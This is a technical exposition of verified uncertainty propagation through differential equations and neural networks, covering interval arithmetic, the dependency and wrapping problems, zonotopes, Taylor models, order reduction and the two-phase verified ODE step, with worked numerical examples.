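# Verified uncertainty propagation through nonlinear dynamical systems and neural networks

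## What a verified bound is and why plain intervals overestimate

Verified uncertainty propagation computes guaranteed bounds on a mathematical model's outputs when its inputs are known only imprecisely. The models here are differential equations, which describe things that change continuously in time, such as a chemical reaction or an aircraft in flight, and neural networks, which are functions whose many numerical weights are learned in training. Inputs to either have tolerances, such as a sensor's accuracy of a tenth of a degree or the gap between two published figures for a reaction rate. A single run on a best guess ignores these tolerances, whereas a verified method takes the whole range of inputs at once and returns a set that provably contains every result.

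### Two problems of the same form

An *initial value problem* consists of a differential equation x′ = f(x, p) and a starting state x(0). Here x is a vector of numbers that describes the state of the system, x′ is its rate of change, and p is a vector of fixed parameters such as masses or reaction rates. Textbooks use a single starting point, but *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026) uses a box of them, because in biology or physics the exact point is unknown. The set of possible starting states is the *initial set*. The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the system can be in at that time, starting anywhere in the initial set. Uncertain parameters can be included by adding them to the state with the equation p′ = 0. The solutions must exist up to the time being studied. For example, the solution of x′ = x² that starts at 1 grows to infinity as t approaches 1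 and does not exist beyond that time.

A *feed-forward neural network* is a fixed chain of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, z = Wx + b, where x is the layer's input vector, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. It then applies a nonlinear *activation function* to every component of z, though the last layer often omits this step. The most common activation in verification work is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Without activations, the whole network would be a single affine map.

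F denotes the map from input to result. For the differential equation, F takes a starting state to the state at time t. For the network, it takes an input vector to an output vector. Given a set X of possible inputs, we want F(X), the set of all F(x) with x in X. Computing F(X) exactly is rarely feasible, so verified methods compute an *enclosure*, a set Y that provably contains F(X). A method is *sound* if the set it returns always contains every possible result.

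Soundness supports conclusions in only one direction. For example, some outputs may be unsafe, such as those where two aircraft come too close. If Y contains no unsafe output, then no input in X leads to one. If Y does contain one, we can't yet tell whether some input in X leads to it or Y is simply too large. The interval from minus infinity to infinity is a sound enclosure for any set of real numbers, but it is useless, so the width of an enclosure matters as much as its soundness.

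Running the model on sample inputs yields the opposite kind of information. Each run exhibits a result that does occur, which means that sampling can find a violation, but any finite number of runs leaves infinitely many inputs untried. Take a network with one input x in [0, 1], three ReLU neurons and the output

max(0, k(x − ½) + 1) − 2·max(0, k(x − ½)) + max(0, k(x − ½) − 1), with k = 1,000,000.

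This output is 0 almost everywhere and rises to 1 in a spike two millionths wide around x = ½. A hundred thousand uniformly random inputs have about an 82% chance of all missing the spike, in which case the tester would see only zeros. The tester could argue statistically that any such spike is probably narrow, but not that there is none. Differential equations add another source of error because a simulation only approximates the solution, and Zhang and Yap point out that the approximation errors typically grow exponentially with time.

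A range represents ignorance rather than randomness. Knowing that x lies in [0, 1] does not imply that all values in between are equally likely. If x is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], then x² falls below ¼ half of the time. If x² is uniformly distributed on [0, 1] instead, it falls below ¼ a quarter of the time. The range alone does not justify either figure. P-boxes, which bracket an imprecisely known distribution between two others, are for people who know more than a range but less than a distribution. In *Practical aspects of interval computation*, Ramon Moore (1968) reported that people very often suggested a probabilistic version of his methods. He saw a great difficulty in saying precisely in what sense a computed "probabilistic interval" contains the exact result, and with what probability.

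### Interval arithmetic

The simplest sound method replaces every number in a calculation with a range. The subject is usually dated to 1966, when Moore published the book *Interval Analysis*. Hansen's *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore* (2001) says that Moore had the idea in the spring of 1958 and had released a report on its computer implementation by January 1959. The obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016) mentions scattered inventions of interval methods in Russia from the 1920s on, by Leonid Kantorovich among others, but these did not start a school of research.

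*Interval arithmetic* has one rule for each operation:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]
- 1/[a, b] = [1/b, 1/a], provided that 0 does not lie in [a, b]

For an increasing function such as ReLU, applying the function to both endpoints gives the output interval. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a neuron that computes 2x₁ + x₂ and then applies ReLU, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. The affine part gives [2·0 + 2, 2·1 + 3] = [2, 5], and ReLU leaves this range unchanged.

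Each rule gives the exact range of its single operation. Longer calculations have a weaker but still sound guarantee, called the *inclusion property*: if every input lies in its interval, the true result lies in the computed interval. This follows by induction. If the intervals after ten operations contain the true intermediate values, then the eleventh rule produces an interval that contains the eleventh value, and so on. A related property, inclusion monotonicity, is that narrowing the input intervals never produces a result interval that extends outside the original one.

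Computers store only finitely many digits, so the program uses *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up. To two decimals, 1/3 becomes [0.33, 0.34]. Early machines had no instruction for this. A recollection in *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* describes how the University of Karlsruhe and a manufacturer added downward rounding to a computer's hardware in three hours. They obtained upward rounding by negating a number, rounding down and negating again. Without outward rounding, the inclusion property is guaranteed only in exact arithmetic, which also matters for neural network verifiers.

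Moore's 1968 paper demonstrates the value of intervals with the numbers Iₙ = (1/e)∫₀¹ xⁿeˣ dx, which satisfy Iₙ = 1 − n·Iₙ₋₁. To three digits, I₀ is 0.632. Starting from 0.63 and applying the formula seven times gives I₇ = 10.8, but the true value is 0.112. The same calculation with the interval [0.63, 0.64] gives [−39.6, 10.8], which is correct but so wide that it shows no digit of the answer is reliable. Running the formula backwards from I₇ in [0.11, 0.12] gives I₀ to within about two millionths.

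The interval for I₇ is huge because the problem is sensitive to its starting value, not because of interval arithmetic. Step n multiplies the error by n, so after seven steps a difference of 0.01 in I₀ becomes a difference of 50.4. As I₀ ranges over [0.63, 0.64], I₇ ranges over [−39.6, 10.8]. When an interval is wide for this reason, only better data can narrow it.

A verified bound also does not show that the model is correct. Moore tells of a physicist who distrusted some computed results and blamed rounding errors. Rerunning the computation in interval arithmetic showed that rounding had affected no result by more than one unit in the sixth decimal place. The problem was in the mathematical description of the physical process.

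### The dependency problem

Other wide results come from the method itself. Consider x − x² for x in [0, 1]. The true range is [0, 0.25], with the maximum at x = ½. Interval arithmetic first finds that x² lies in [0, 1] and then computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], which is eight times as wide as the true range. The lower end, −1, would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. This is called the *dependency problem*, because interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of one variable as if they varied independently. Moore described it this way and noted its effect in long calculations with many subtractions, where true errors cancel but interval widths only add up.

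The result depends on how one writes the formula. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta, in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*, evaluate the same function as x(1 − x). Since 1 − x lies in [0, 1], the product is [0, 1]·[0, 1] = [0, 1], which is better but still four times too wide. Completing the square gives ¼ − (x − ½)², in which x occurs once, and the result is exactly [0, 0.25], provided squaring has its own rule. Multiplying [−½, ½] by itself would give [−¼, ¼] and make the result too wide again. In general, an expression in which every variable occurs only once yields the exact range.

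Such a form does not always exist. Kosheleva and colleagues prove that no rewriting of x₁³ − x₁x₂ makes interval arithmetic return the exact range. Interval rules compute the endpoints of a result from earlier endpoints by adding, multiplying, dividing and taking the smaller or larger of two numbers. But with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ fixed between 1 and 3, the true minimum is −(2/3)·x₂·√(x₂/3), and no finite combination of those operations produces a square root. The limitation comes from interval arithmetic, since school calculus finds this minimum easily.

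Subdivision always helps. Moore's book shows that cutting the input range into pieces, evaluating each piece and taking the union can make the bounds on a rational function as sharp as one likes. For x − x², ten equal pieces give [−0.1, 0.35], and a hundred give [−0.01, 0.26]. The excess shrinks in proportion to the width of the pieces. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ten pieces per input means a million boxes for six inputs, and an image classifier has thousands of inputs.

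Variables repeat often in neural networks because every neuron in a layer takes the same inputs. The spike network above shows how much this repetition can widen an interval bound. Over [0, 1], its three ReLU neurons have the ranges [0, 500,001], [0, 500,000] and [0, 499,999], and combining these in the output formula gives [−1,000,000, 1,000,000]. This interval contains the spike that random testing missed, but the network can never output nearly all of the other values in it. An engineer could not use either result to determine whether the output can exceed, say, 2.

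### The wrapping effect

Interval arithmetic can overestimate even when no formula repeats a variable. In several dimensions it gives one range per coordinate, which makes a box with sides parallel to the axes. Take x′ = y, y′ = −x, the equation of an idealised pendulum. Its solutions circle the origin at constant speed, so the reachable set is always the initial set, rotated. Zhang and Yap start with a square of side 0.1 centred at (1, 0). After an eighth of a turn the square stands on one corner, and the smallest box around it has side 0.1·√2, about 0.14. A method that proceeds in time steps uses this box as its next initial set, including four corner regions that no solution has entered. The next eighth of a turn tilts this larger box, so the box around it must be larger still. After eight steps the square is back at its starting position, still with side 0.1, but the computed box has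 side 0.1·(√2)⁸ = 1.6, sixteen times too wide.

This is the *wrapping effect*, which Moore recognised and named. It is the overestimation that builds up when a method re-encloses a set at each step in a shape that does not fit it. Better formulas do not prevent it. In the rotation, x and y each occur once in the sum for each new coordinate, so both ranges are exact and the box is the smallest possible, but the box still loses the relation between the coordinates.

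Shorter time steps make the overestimation worse, although they usually make a simulation more accurate. Rotating a box by an angle θ and enclosing the result in a new axis-aligned box multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Over a full turn, the width grows by a factor of 16 with eight steps and 72 with sixteen, and the factor approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink further. Moore's figures for this equation agree rather well with this calculation. Over six units of time, for which the limiting factor is e⁶, or about 403, the error bounds grew 420-fold. When Moore used coordinates that move with the solution, they grew about 15-fold.

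The wrapping effect can ruin the analysis of a stable system. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) studies a digital filter that computes each output as 1.8 times the previous output minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a contribution from an input signal between 9.95 and 10.05. In ordinary arithmetic the output settles near 14. In interval arithmetic the width of the output is 117 after 10 steps, about 10³³ after 100 and about 4·10¹⁷⁰ after 500. Subtracting an interval adds its width, so the widths obey the filter's equation with the minus sign turned into a plus. Written as a matrix iteration, the true system has a long-run growth factor of 0.95 per step, so errors die out, but replacing every matrix entry with its absolute value, as interval arithmetic does for the widths, raises the factor to 2.2.

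Layers of a network play the same role as time steps. In Albarghouthi's example, two ReLU neurons receive the same x in [0, 1]. Their joint outputs (x, x) form a diagonal line, but the interval enclosure is the entire unit square. If the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the true result is 0, but the computed one is [−1, 1]. *Interval analysis* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics warns that in sufficiently large problems the final interval is often so wide that the problem is practically unsolved.

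A box can also fit poorly when no error accumulates over steps. Zhang and Yap discuss an old example with the equations x′ = 0, y′ = x² and an initial set that is the line segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). At time 1 the reachable set is the parabolic arc y = x². The smallest box around it is [−1, 1] × [0, 1], most of which is far from the arc. Other convex shapes also fail, because any convex set that contains both ends of the arc contains their midpoint (0, 1), and every point of the arc differs from (0, 1) by at least 0.618 in some coordinate. Many small boxes together can follow the curve, but Zhang and Yap's program used 213 boxes for a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 for a tolerance of 0.02. Zonotopes, which are sums of scaled vectors around a centre, preserve linear relations between coordinates, so they can handle the rotating square, but they are convex and cannot follow the arc. Taylor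 models, which consist of a polynomial plus an error interval, can represent the arc exactly.

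## Zonotopes, Taylor models and other set representations

The dependency problem and the wrapping effect both arise because a box stores the range of each quantity but not which quantities vary together. A program can keep that information by assigning a symbol to every source of uncertainty and representing each computed quantity as a formula in these symbols.

### Affine forms and zonotopes

Suppose two thermometers read 20 and 21 degrees. Each has an error of its own of up to 0.1 degrees. Because a technician calibrated both against the same faulty reference, they also share an error of up to 0.5 degrees. *Affine arithmetic* represents the two temperatures as

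X = 20 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₂ and Y = 21 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.1ε₃,

where each ε is an unknown number between −1 and 1. Such an expression is an *affine form*. The shared error has the same symbol in both forms, so it cancels in the difference: Y − X = 1 + 0.1ε₃ − 0.1ε₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. Interval arithmetic starts from X in [19.4, 20.6] and Y in [20.4, 21.6] and returns [−0.2, 2.2], which doesn't even settle which place is warmer.

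The possible pairs (X, Y) fill a narrow hexagon along a diagonal, with about 31% of the area of the box around it. In general, a list of affine forms with common symbols describes a *zonotope*,

Z = {c + Gβ : β in [−1, 1]^q}.

The vector c is the centre, the q columns of the matrix G are the *generators*, and β lists the values of the symbols. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a zonotope as the shadow of a q-dimensional cube. The hexagon of temperatures, for example, is a shadow of a three-dimensional cube.

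An affine map x → Wx + b turns Z into the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators WG. This is exact because the formula substitutes one affine expression into another. The sum of two sets that vary independently contains every point of one plus every point of the other. For two zonotopes, adding the centres and writing the generator matrices side by side gives this sum exactly. The smallest box around Z is c ± |G|1, where each entry of |G|1 is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of G.

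This is enough to keep the rotating square from widening, whereas boxes widened it 16-fold in one turn. Its centre is (1, 0) and its generators are (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05). Each eighth of a turn multiplies the centre and the generators by the same rotation matrix R. After eight steps the total factor is R⁸, the identity matrix, so the square returns to its starting position with side 0.1. The program can still compute the enclosing box at any step, for example to check whether a state can touch a wall, but it computes the next step from the zonotope. A sound program also bounds the rounding errors in the entries of G and adds these bounds as small extra generators.

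Zonotopes are also compact to store. A zonotope with m generators in n dimensions has up to 2·C(m, n − 1) flat faces, where C counts combinations (Kousik, 2026). With 20 generators in 10 dimensions, 210 numbers describe a zonotope with up to 335,920 faces. Kousik's paper, *Zonotents*, also equips zonotopes with probability densities.

The formula for sums is exact only for sets that vary independently. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, therefore distinguish a symbolic expression from the set of its values. The expression s − s is 0, but subtracting the set of values of s, [−1, 1], from itself gives [−2, 2], because set subtraction treats the two terms as independent. Their method labels every column of G with its symbol. To add two zonotopes, it adds the columns with the same label and places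 the remaining ones side by side. This matters when a neural network controls a physical system, because the network's output and the system's state depend on the same initial uncertainty.

### What a nonlinear operation costs

Multiplying two affine forms gives

(x₀ + Σxᵢεᵢ)(y₀ + Σyᵢεᵢ) = x₀y₀ + Σ(x₀yᵢ + y₀xᵢ)εᵢ + (Σxᵢεᵢ)(Σyᵢεᵢ).

The last term is quadratic, so it does not fit into an affine form. Its absolute value is at most (Σ|xᵢ|)(Σ|yᵢ|), and the generic rule replaces it with this bound times a new symbol. Similarly, for other nonlinear functions, the program picks a straight line close to the function over the current range, bounds the gap between the two, and gives the gap its own symbol. In a small example by Koller and colleagues, a layer of two ReLU neurons turns a zonotope with two generators into one with three. Each new symbol is sound but is treated as independent of all the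 others, even though the error it represents is a function of them.

The expression x − x² on [0, 1], for which interval arithmetic returned [−1, 1], shows the effect. With x = 0.5 + 0.5ε, the square is 0.25 + 0.5ε + 0.25ε². The generic rule replaces ε² with a new symbol ε′ between −1 and 1. Subtracting the result from x cancels the ε terms and leaves 0.25 − 0.25ε′, or [0, 0.5]. This range is a quarter as wide as the interval arithmetic result but twice as wide as the true range, because the generic rule allows ε² to be negative. A rule for squares replaces ε² with 0.5 + 0.5ε′ instead, so x² becomes 0.375 + 0.5ε + 0.125ε′. Then x − x² = 0.125 − 0.125ε′, whose range [0, 0.25] is exact.

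Even the generic rule improves quickly on narrow input ranges, because the term it discards shrinks with the square of the input's width. When [0, 1] is split into ten equal pieces, the rule bounds x − x² by [0, 0.255], and with a hundred pieces by [0, 0.25005]. Using ten times as many pieces reduces the excess over the true maximum of 0.25 by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 10 for interval arithmetic.

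Even when the range of each variable is exact, the enclosure of their joint values may not be. The pairs (x, x − x²) form an arc, but the affine forms 0.5 + 0.5ε and 0.125 − 0.125ε′ share no symbol, so together they describe the whole rectangle [0, 1] × [0, 0.25]. Any later calculation that combines x with x − x² starts from this rectangle. To keep the arc, the program must store ε² as a term.

### Taylor models

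A *Taylor model* of order d consists of a polynomial p of degree at most d and an interval E. Given a box D of inputs and a point c in D, it encloses a function f if f(x) − p(x − c) lies in E for every x in D. For x − x², the second-order Taylor model is 0.25 − 0.25ε² with E = [0, 0]. Since ε² lies in [0, 1], the range is again [0, 0.25], and this time the enclosure of the pair (x, x − x²) is exactly the arc.

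For two Taylor models (p, E) and (q, F) on the same box, the sum is (p + q, E + F). The product is harder, because pq can have a degree of up to 2d. The program keeps the terms of pq up to degree d and moves everything else into the error interval, which becomes

B(terms of pq above degree d) + B(p)·F + B(q)·E + E·F,

where B stands for any interval that contains the polynomial's range over D. A worked example appears in INTLAB's *DEMOTAYLORMODEL Short demonstration of the Taylor model toolbox*, the guide to part of a MATLAB library for verified computing. It multiplies p = 2 + x₁ − x₂ + 3x₁²x₂³ by q = 3 − x₁²x₂³ with both variables in [−1, 1] and a degree limit of 7. The full product contains the term −3x₁⁴x₂⁶, of degree 10. The program drops this term from the polynomial and adds its range, [−3, 0], to the error interval. Rounding errors in the coefficients go to the same place.

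Taylor models are named after the Taylor series used to approximate functions such as exp and sin. For |x| ≤ 0.1, eˣ differs from 1 + x + x²/2 by at most e^0.1·0.1³/6, or about 0.00018, so the polynomial and the interval [−0.0002, 0.0002] together form a Taylor model of eˣ.

The calculation preserves all dependencies up to degree d, but bounding the range of the resulting polynomial with interval arithmetic brings the dependency problem back. For the polynomial p above, INTLAB computes the bound [−3, 7], but the true range is [−1, 5]. (The guide gives [−3, 5], but the smallest value of p is −1, at x₁ = x₂ = −1.) *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) mentions two sharper methods, both of which take more time than interval arithmetic. One rewrites p in the Bernstein basis, where the smallest and largest coefficients bound the range, and the other uses verified global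 optimisation.

In several dimensions, a vector of Taylor models can follow curved shapes. INTLAB's demonstration applies the map (x − y(0.125 + 2y), y + 6x³) four times to a square of side 0.2, which bends it. Taylor models of order 18 follow the bent outline with almost no gap, while interval and affine arithmetic produce boxes and convex polygons that are clearly too large. Their drawback is the number of coefficients. A polynomial of degree 10 in six variables has up to 8,008, and every multiplication combines two such lists. For differential equations with an exactly known starting point, INTLAB's advice is to try other solvers first because they usually run much faster.

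Raising the degree of a Taylor polynomial can widen the enclosure instead of tightening it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, examine 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. The enclosure from a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. This happens because the denominator is zero at the complex numbers ±0.2i, and a Taylor series converges only up to the distance from its centre to the nearest such point. Chebyshev expansions fit the polynomial to the whole interval instead of to one point, and at the same degree their enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Taylor expansion has the same problem with the smooth switches in modern controllers, whose complex singularities move closer to the real line as the switch gets steeper.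 Using Chebyshev expansions instead requires little change, since the format is still a polynomial plus an error bound. Nearly all current reachability tools nevertheless use Taylor expansions, which is reasonable for narrow sets because a Taylor polynomial is hard to improve on near its centre.

### Corners, curves and unions

Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so cutting one along a straight line usually leaves a set that is no longer a zonotope. Such cuts arise whenever a system behaves differently on two sides of a boundary, as a ReLU neuron does at 0. A *constrained zonotope* adds linear equations for the symbols:

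{c + Gβ : β in [−1, 1]^q, Aβ = b}.

With enough symbols and equations, a constrained zonotope can represent any bounded convex polytope, and linear maps, sums and intersections are all exact. Raghuraman and Koeln (2020), in *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes*, show that cutting a zonotope with one linear inequality adds one generator and one equation. Their example is the parallelogram with centre 0 and generators (1, 0) and (1, 2), cut by 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. On the parallelogram, 3x₁ + x₂ equals 3β₁ + 5β₂, which ranges from −8 to 8. They add a symbol β₃ whose generator is zero, and the equation 3β₁ + 5β₂ + 5.5β₃ = −2.5. Since β₃ lies between −1 and 1, the equation restricts 3β₁ + 5β₂ to the range from −8 to 3, which is the part the inequality allows.

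Exact bounds, however, take more computation. The box c ± |G|1 still contains the set, but computing it does not use the equations. Finding the smallest box requires solving two linear programs per coordinate, one for each bound. A linear program is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

*Star sets*, which several neural network verifiers use, are constrained zonotopes in a different notation. Kousik defines a star set as an affine image of a polytope, {c + Vα : Cα ≤ d}, where the *predicate* Cα ≤ d restricts the variables α. A slack variable turns an inequality into an equation, and Koller and colleagues write constrained zonotopes with inequalities directly. If the predicate is linear and bounded, both formats describe exactly the bounded convex polytopes. Cutting a star set with a half-space adds a row to C but no new variable. Other authors allow arbitrary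 predicates, so a star set need not be convex. Kochdumper and Althoff object that it is then unclear how to compute some operations, such as applying a nonlinear map.

Their own *polynomial zonotopes* give up convexity in a more controlled way. The symbols may appear in products and powers, as in this example from their paper:

(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

The α's can occur in several terms and so preserve dependencies, while each β occurs in only one term and collects errors. Every bounded polytope and every set that a Taylor model describes can be written in this form. The parabolic arc that no convex set could match is (α, α²). A Taylor model collects its errors in a box, but the β terms form a zonotope, so a rotation does not widen the error set.

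Linear maps and sums of polynomial zonotopes are exact, whether or not the summands share symbols. Quadratic maps are exact if there are no β terms, but they can increase the number of terms from h to h². Earlier polynomial zonotope formats reserved a generator for every possible product of symbols up to a given degree, or 30,045,015 generators for 20 symbols and degree 10. Kochdumper and Althoff store only the terms that occur.

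The intersection of a polynomial zonotope with another set may not be a polynomial zonotope. Every polynomial zonotope is a continuous image of a cube and so is in one piece, but restricting the arc (α, α²) to y ≥ ½ leaves two pieces. No polynomial zonotope of any degree can represent the graph of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. Xie and Alanwar derive this from a theorem about which sets polynomial equations and inequalities can describe.

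Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, represent sets made of several pieces by adding N binary symbols, each equal to −1 or 1, to a constrained zonotope. Each combination of values shifts the centre and the equations, so the result is a union of up to 2^N nonempty constrained zonotopes. They designed the format for systems that switch between different linear laws. In these systems, the number of convex pieces can double with every switch, but the storage for a hybrid zonotope grows only linearly. Listing the pieces can still take exponential time, and Bird and colleagues recommend the format mainly for analyses that never need the list.

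Hybrid zonotopes suit ReLU networks because the graph of ReLU consists of two line segments. A ReLU neuron is *unstable* if its input can be either negative or positive over the input set. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, represent such neurons exactly with binary symbols. To limit computation, they cap the number of binary symbols and rank the unstable neurons by the area of the triangle enclosing the two segments. For neurons they don't represent exactly, they replace the graph with a *relaxation*, here the enclosing triangle. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) combines binary symbols with polynomial terms, so that the pieces can be curved.

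| Representation | Sets it can describe | Exact operations | Growth in storage | Exact bounds on a coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | Symmetric polytopes of a special kind | Affine maps, sums | Sums combine the generators; nonlinear operations add new ones | Sum of absolute values |
| Constrained zonotope | All bounded convex polytopes | Also intersections | One generator and one equation per cut | Linear programs |
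| Star set with linear predicate | The same, if bounded | The same | One inequality per cut | Linear programs |
| Polynomial zonotope | Polynomial images of a cube, often curved | Affine maps, sums, polynomial maps | Up to h² terms after a quadratic map | Range of a polynomial, hard in general |
| Hybrid zonotope | Finite unions of bounded polytopes | Affine maps, sums, intersections, unions, ReLU | Linear, with a binary symbol for each exact unstable neuron | Search over binary values, exponential at worst |

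### Order reduction

All of these descriptions grow during a long calculation. In the digital filter whose interval width reached 4·10¹⁷⁰ after 500 steps, a zonotope would keep the output narrow, because the filter's linear map is exact for zonotopes and shrinks old errors. But each new input value adds its own uncertainty, so after 500 steps the two-dimensional state would have about 500 generators. Programs therefore have to discard detail in a sound way. Taylor models do this by truncation, Zhang and Xu by relaxing neurons, and zonotopes by *order reduction*, which replaces a zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators. A zonotope's *order* is its number of generators divided by its dimension.

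*RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) sorts the common zonotope reduction methods into two kinds. *Boxing* keeps some generators, usually the long ones, and encloses the rest in a box. In n dimensions the box needs n generators, one along each axis, with lengths given by the sums of absolute values in the formula for the enclosing box. *Absorption* chooses n generators that form a basis, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens the basis generators enough to cover it.

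The generators (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0.1, 0) span a hexagon of area 8.8. Boxing all three gives a rectangle of area 16.8. Absorption writes (0.1, 0) as 0.05·(1, 1) + 0.05·(1, −1) and lengthens both long generators by 5%, which gives an area of 8.82. But absorption does badly when the basis vectors are nearly parallel. The generators (1, 0), (1, 0.1) and (0, 1) span a hexagon of area 8.4. Writing the third in terms of the first two requires coefficients of −10 and 10, so absorption makes both eleven times as long and gives an area of 48.4, while boxing gives 8.8.

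Boxing has a different weakness, which shows up only over time. A program that boxes all generators after every step has gone back to interval arithmetic, and the rotating square grows again. A higher order weakens the wrapping effect, but repeated boxing still adds to it. RAZeR, a method by Krsmanović and colleagues, therefore chooses between boxing and absorption for each surplus generator. It estimates how much each option would widen the set after the next linear map, and picks the one that widens it less. On eleven nonlinear test scenarios with orders between 3 and 20, it was tighter in almost all cases than the best of four standard methods, for about 10% more running time. It did worse on two groups of benchmarks, ROBE and JET, and Krsmanović and colleagues suspect that the predicted map was inaccurate there. The choice affects only tightness, since both options always return an enclosure.

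*A practical algorithm for volume estimation based on billiard trajectories* (2019) measures how much the volume is overestimated when zonotopes in up to 30 dimensions are reduced by a variant of boxing that aligns the box with the generators' main directions. The overestimation rose with the dimension, but in a fixed dimension it did not rise with the order of the original zonotope.

Enclosing old generators in a box affects dependencies as well as volume, because the box has new symbols that no other quantity shares. If another quantity still depends on the old symbols, the two can no longer cancel. Trapiello and colleagues therefore merge only the least important symbols into a new one. For polynomial zonotopes, Kochdumper and Althoff enclose the shortest terms in a zonotope and then box it. Repeated reductions move more of the set into the β terms, where quadratic maps are no longer exact.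 When the β terms take up too much of the volume, the program reduces them to n generators and treats these as new α's. This cannot restore the lost dependencies, but it lets the program track the new symbols exactly from then on.

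## Computing enclosures of solutions of differential equations

The rotating square was easy because its differential equation has a known solution formula that a program can apply exactly to a zonotope. Most nonlinear equations have no such formula. Ordinary solvers advance in short time steps with an approximate formula and estimate its error. A verified solver has to bound that error, but the error depends on the solution's values during the step, which haven't been computed yet. Moore solved this problem with a two-phase step that most verified solvers still use. The first phase finds a crude box that provably contains the solution throughout the step. The second phase uses this box to bound the error of an accurate formula for the solution at the end of the step.

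### A box for the whole step

Let X₀ be the box of states at the start of a step of length h. The program guesses a larger box B and checks whether

X₀ + [0, h]·f(B) lies in B.

This is the *Picard check*, named after Émile Picard, who constructed solutions by repeatedly substituting a guess into the right side of x(t) = x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds to get the next guess. If a guess stays in B, the next one has slopes in f(B), so it stays in X₀ + [0, h]·f(B), which the check has shown to lie in B. By a fixed-point theorem, some function in B is then unchanged by the substitution, and that function is a solution. The check therefore proves that the solution exists until the end of the step and stays in B.

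For x′ = −x² with X₀ = [0.9, 1.1] and h = 0.1, suppose the program guesses that the solution stays in B = [0.7, 1.1] during the step. On B, the slope −x² lies in [−1.21, −0.49]. Multiplying by [0, 0.1] gives [−0.121, 0], and adding X₀ gives [0.779, 1.1]. This lies in B, so the check succeeds, and the program can continue with the smaller box [0.779, 1.1], which also contains the solution. If the check fails, the program enlarges B or shortens the step.

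Sometimes only a shorter step helps. For x′ = x² and x(0) = 1, a box with upper end b passes the check only if 1 + hb² ≤ b, which is impossible for h above ¼, although the solution exists until t = 1. Each later step can cover at most a quarter of the time remaining until t = 1, so the program never steps across the singularity. For the decay equation x′ = −λx, the check fails whenever h exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 1,000, the program needs at least 1,000 steps per unit of time, even after the solution has decayed to almost zero. Systems that combine such fast decay with slow changes are called *stiff*. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005) point out in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* that the check usually restricts the whole method to the short steps of Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme, however accurate the second phase is.

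Nedialkov, Jackson and Pryce (2001), in *An Effective High-Order Interval Method for Validating Existence and Uniqueness*, proposed a check that uses more terms of the Taylor series in order to allow longer steps. In the version that Zhang and Yap use, the condition is that

X₀ + [0, h]·f⁽¹⁾(X₀) + … + [0, h]ᵏ⁻¹·f⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(X₀) + [0, h]ᵏ·f⁽ᵏ⁾(B) lies in B,

where f⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th Taylor coefficient of the solution as a function of the state. The guess B now appears only in the last term, which hᵏ makes small. Zhang and Yap set k to 20. For x′ = x² from x = 1, this raises the longest possible first step from 0.25 to about 0.45.

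### Tightening with a Taylor series

The second phase expands the solution in time. Differentiating x′ = −x² gives x″ = −2x·x′ = 2x³, so Taylor's theorem yields

x(h) = x₀ − h·x₀² + h²·x(τ)³

for some unknown time τ between 0 and h. Whatever τ is, x(τ) lies in [0.779, 1.1], so the last term lies between 0.0047 and 0.0134. This is an *interval Taylor series*: a truncated series plus an error term that the program evaluates on the box from the first phase. Solvers obtain the higher derivatives automatically from the formula for f.

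Evaluating the series with plain interval arithmetic gives about [0.784, 1.032], while the exact solution x₀/(1 + x₀t) gives [0.826, 0.991]. Solutions of this equation approach one another, but the computed interval is wider than X₀ because x₀ occurs twice in the formula (the dependency problem). Neher and colleagues show that the widths can never decrease under plain evaluation.

The *mean-value form* reduces this dependency problem. If g(x) = x − h·x² is the series without its error term and m is the midpoint of X₀, then by the mean value theorem, every g(x) with x in X₀ lies in g(m) + g′(X₀)·(X₀ − m). Since g(1) = 0.9 and g′(x) = 1 − 0.2x lies in [0.78, 0.82], g(x) differs from 0.9 by at most 0.082. Adding the error term gives an enclosure of about [0.823, 0.995]. Another Taylor term makes the error interval eight times narrower but leaves these bounds unchanged to three decimals, because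 the remaining excess comes mostly from the width of X₀, which a higher order in time does not affect.

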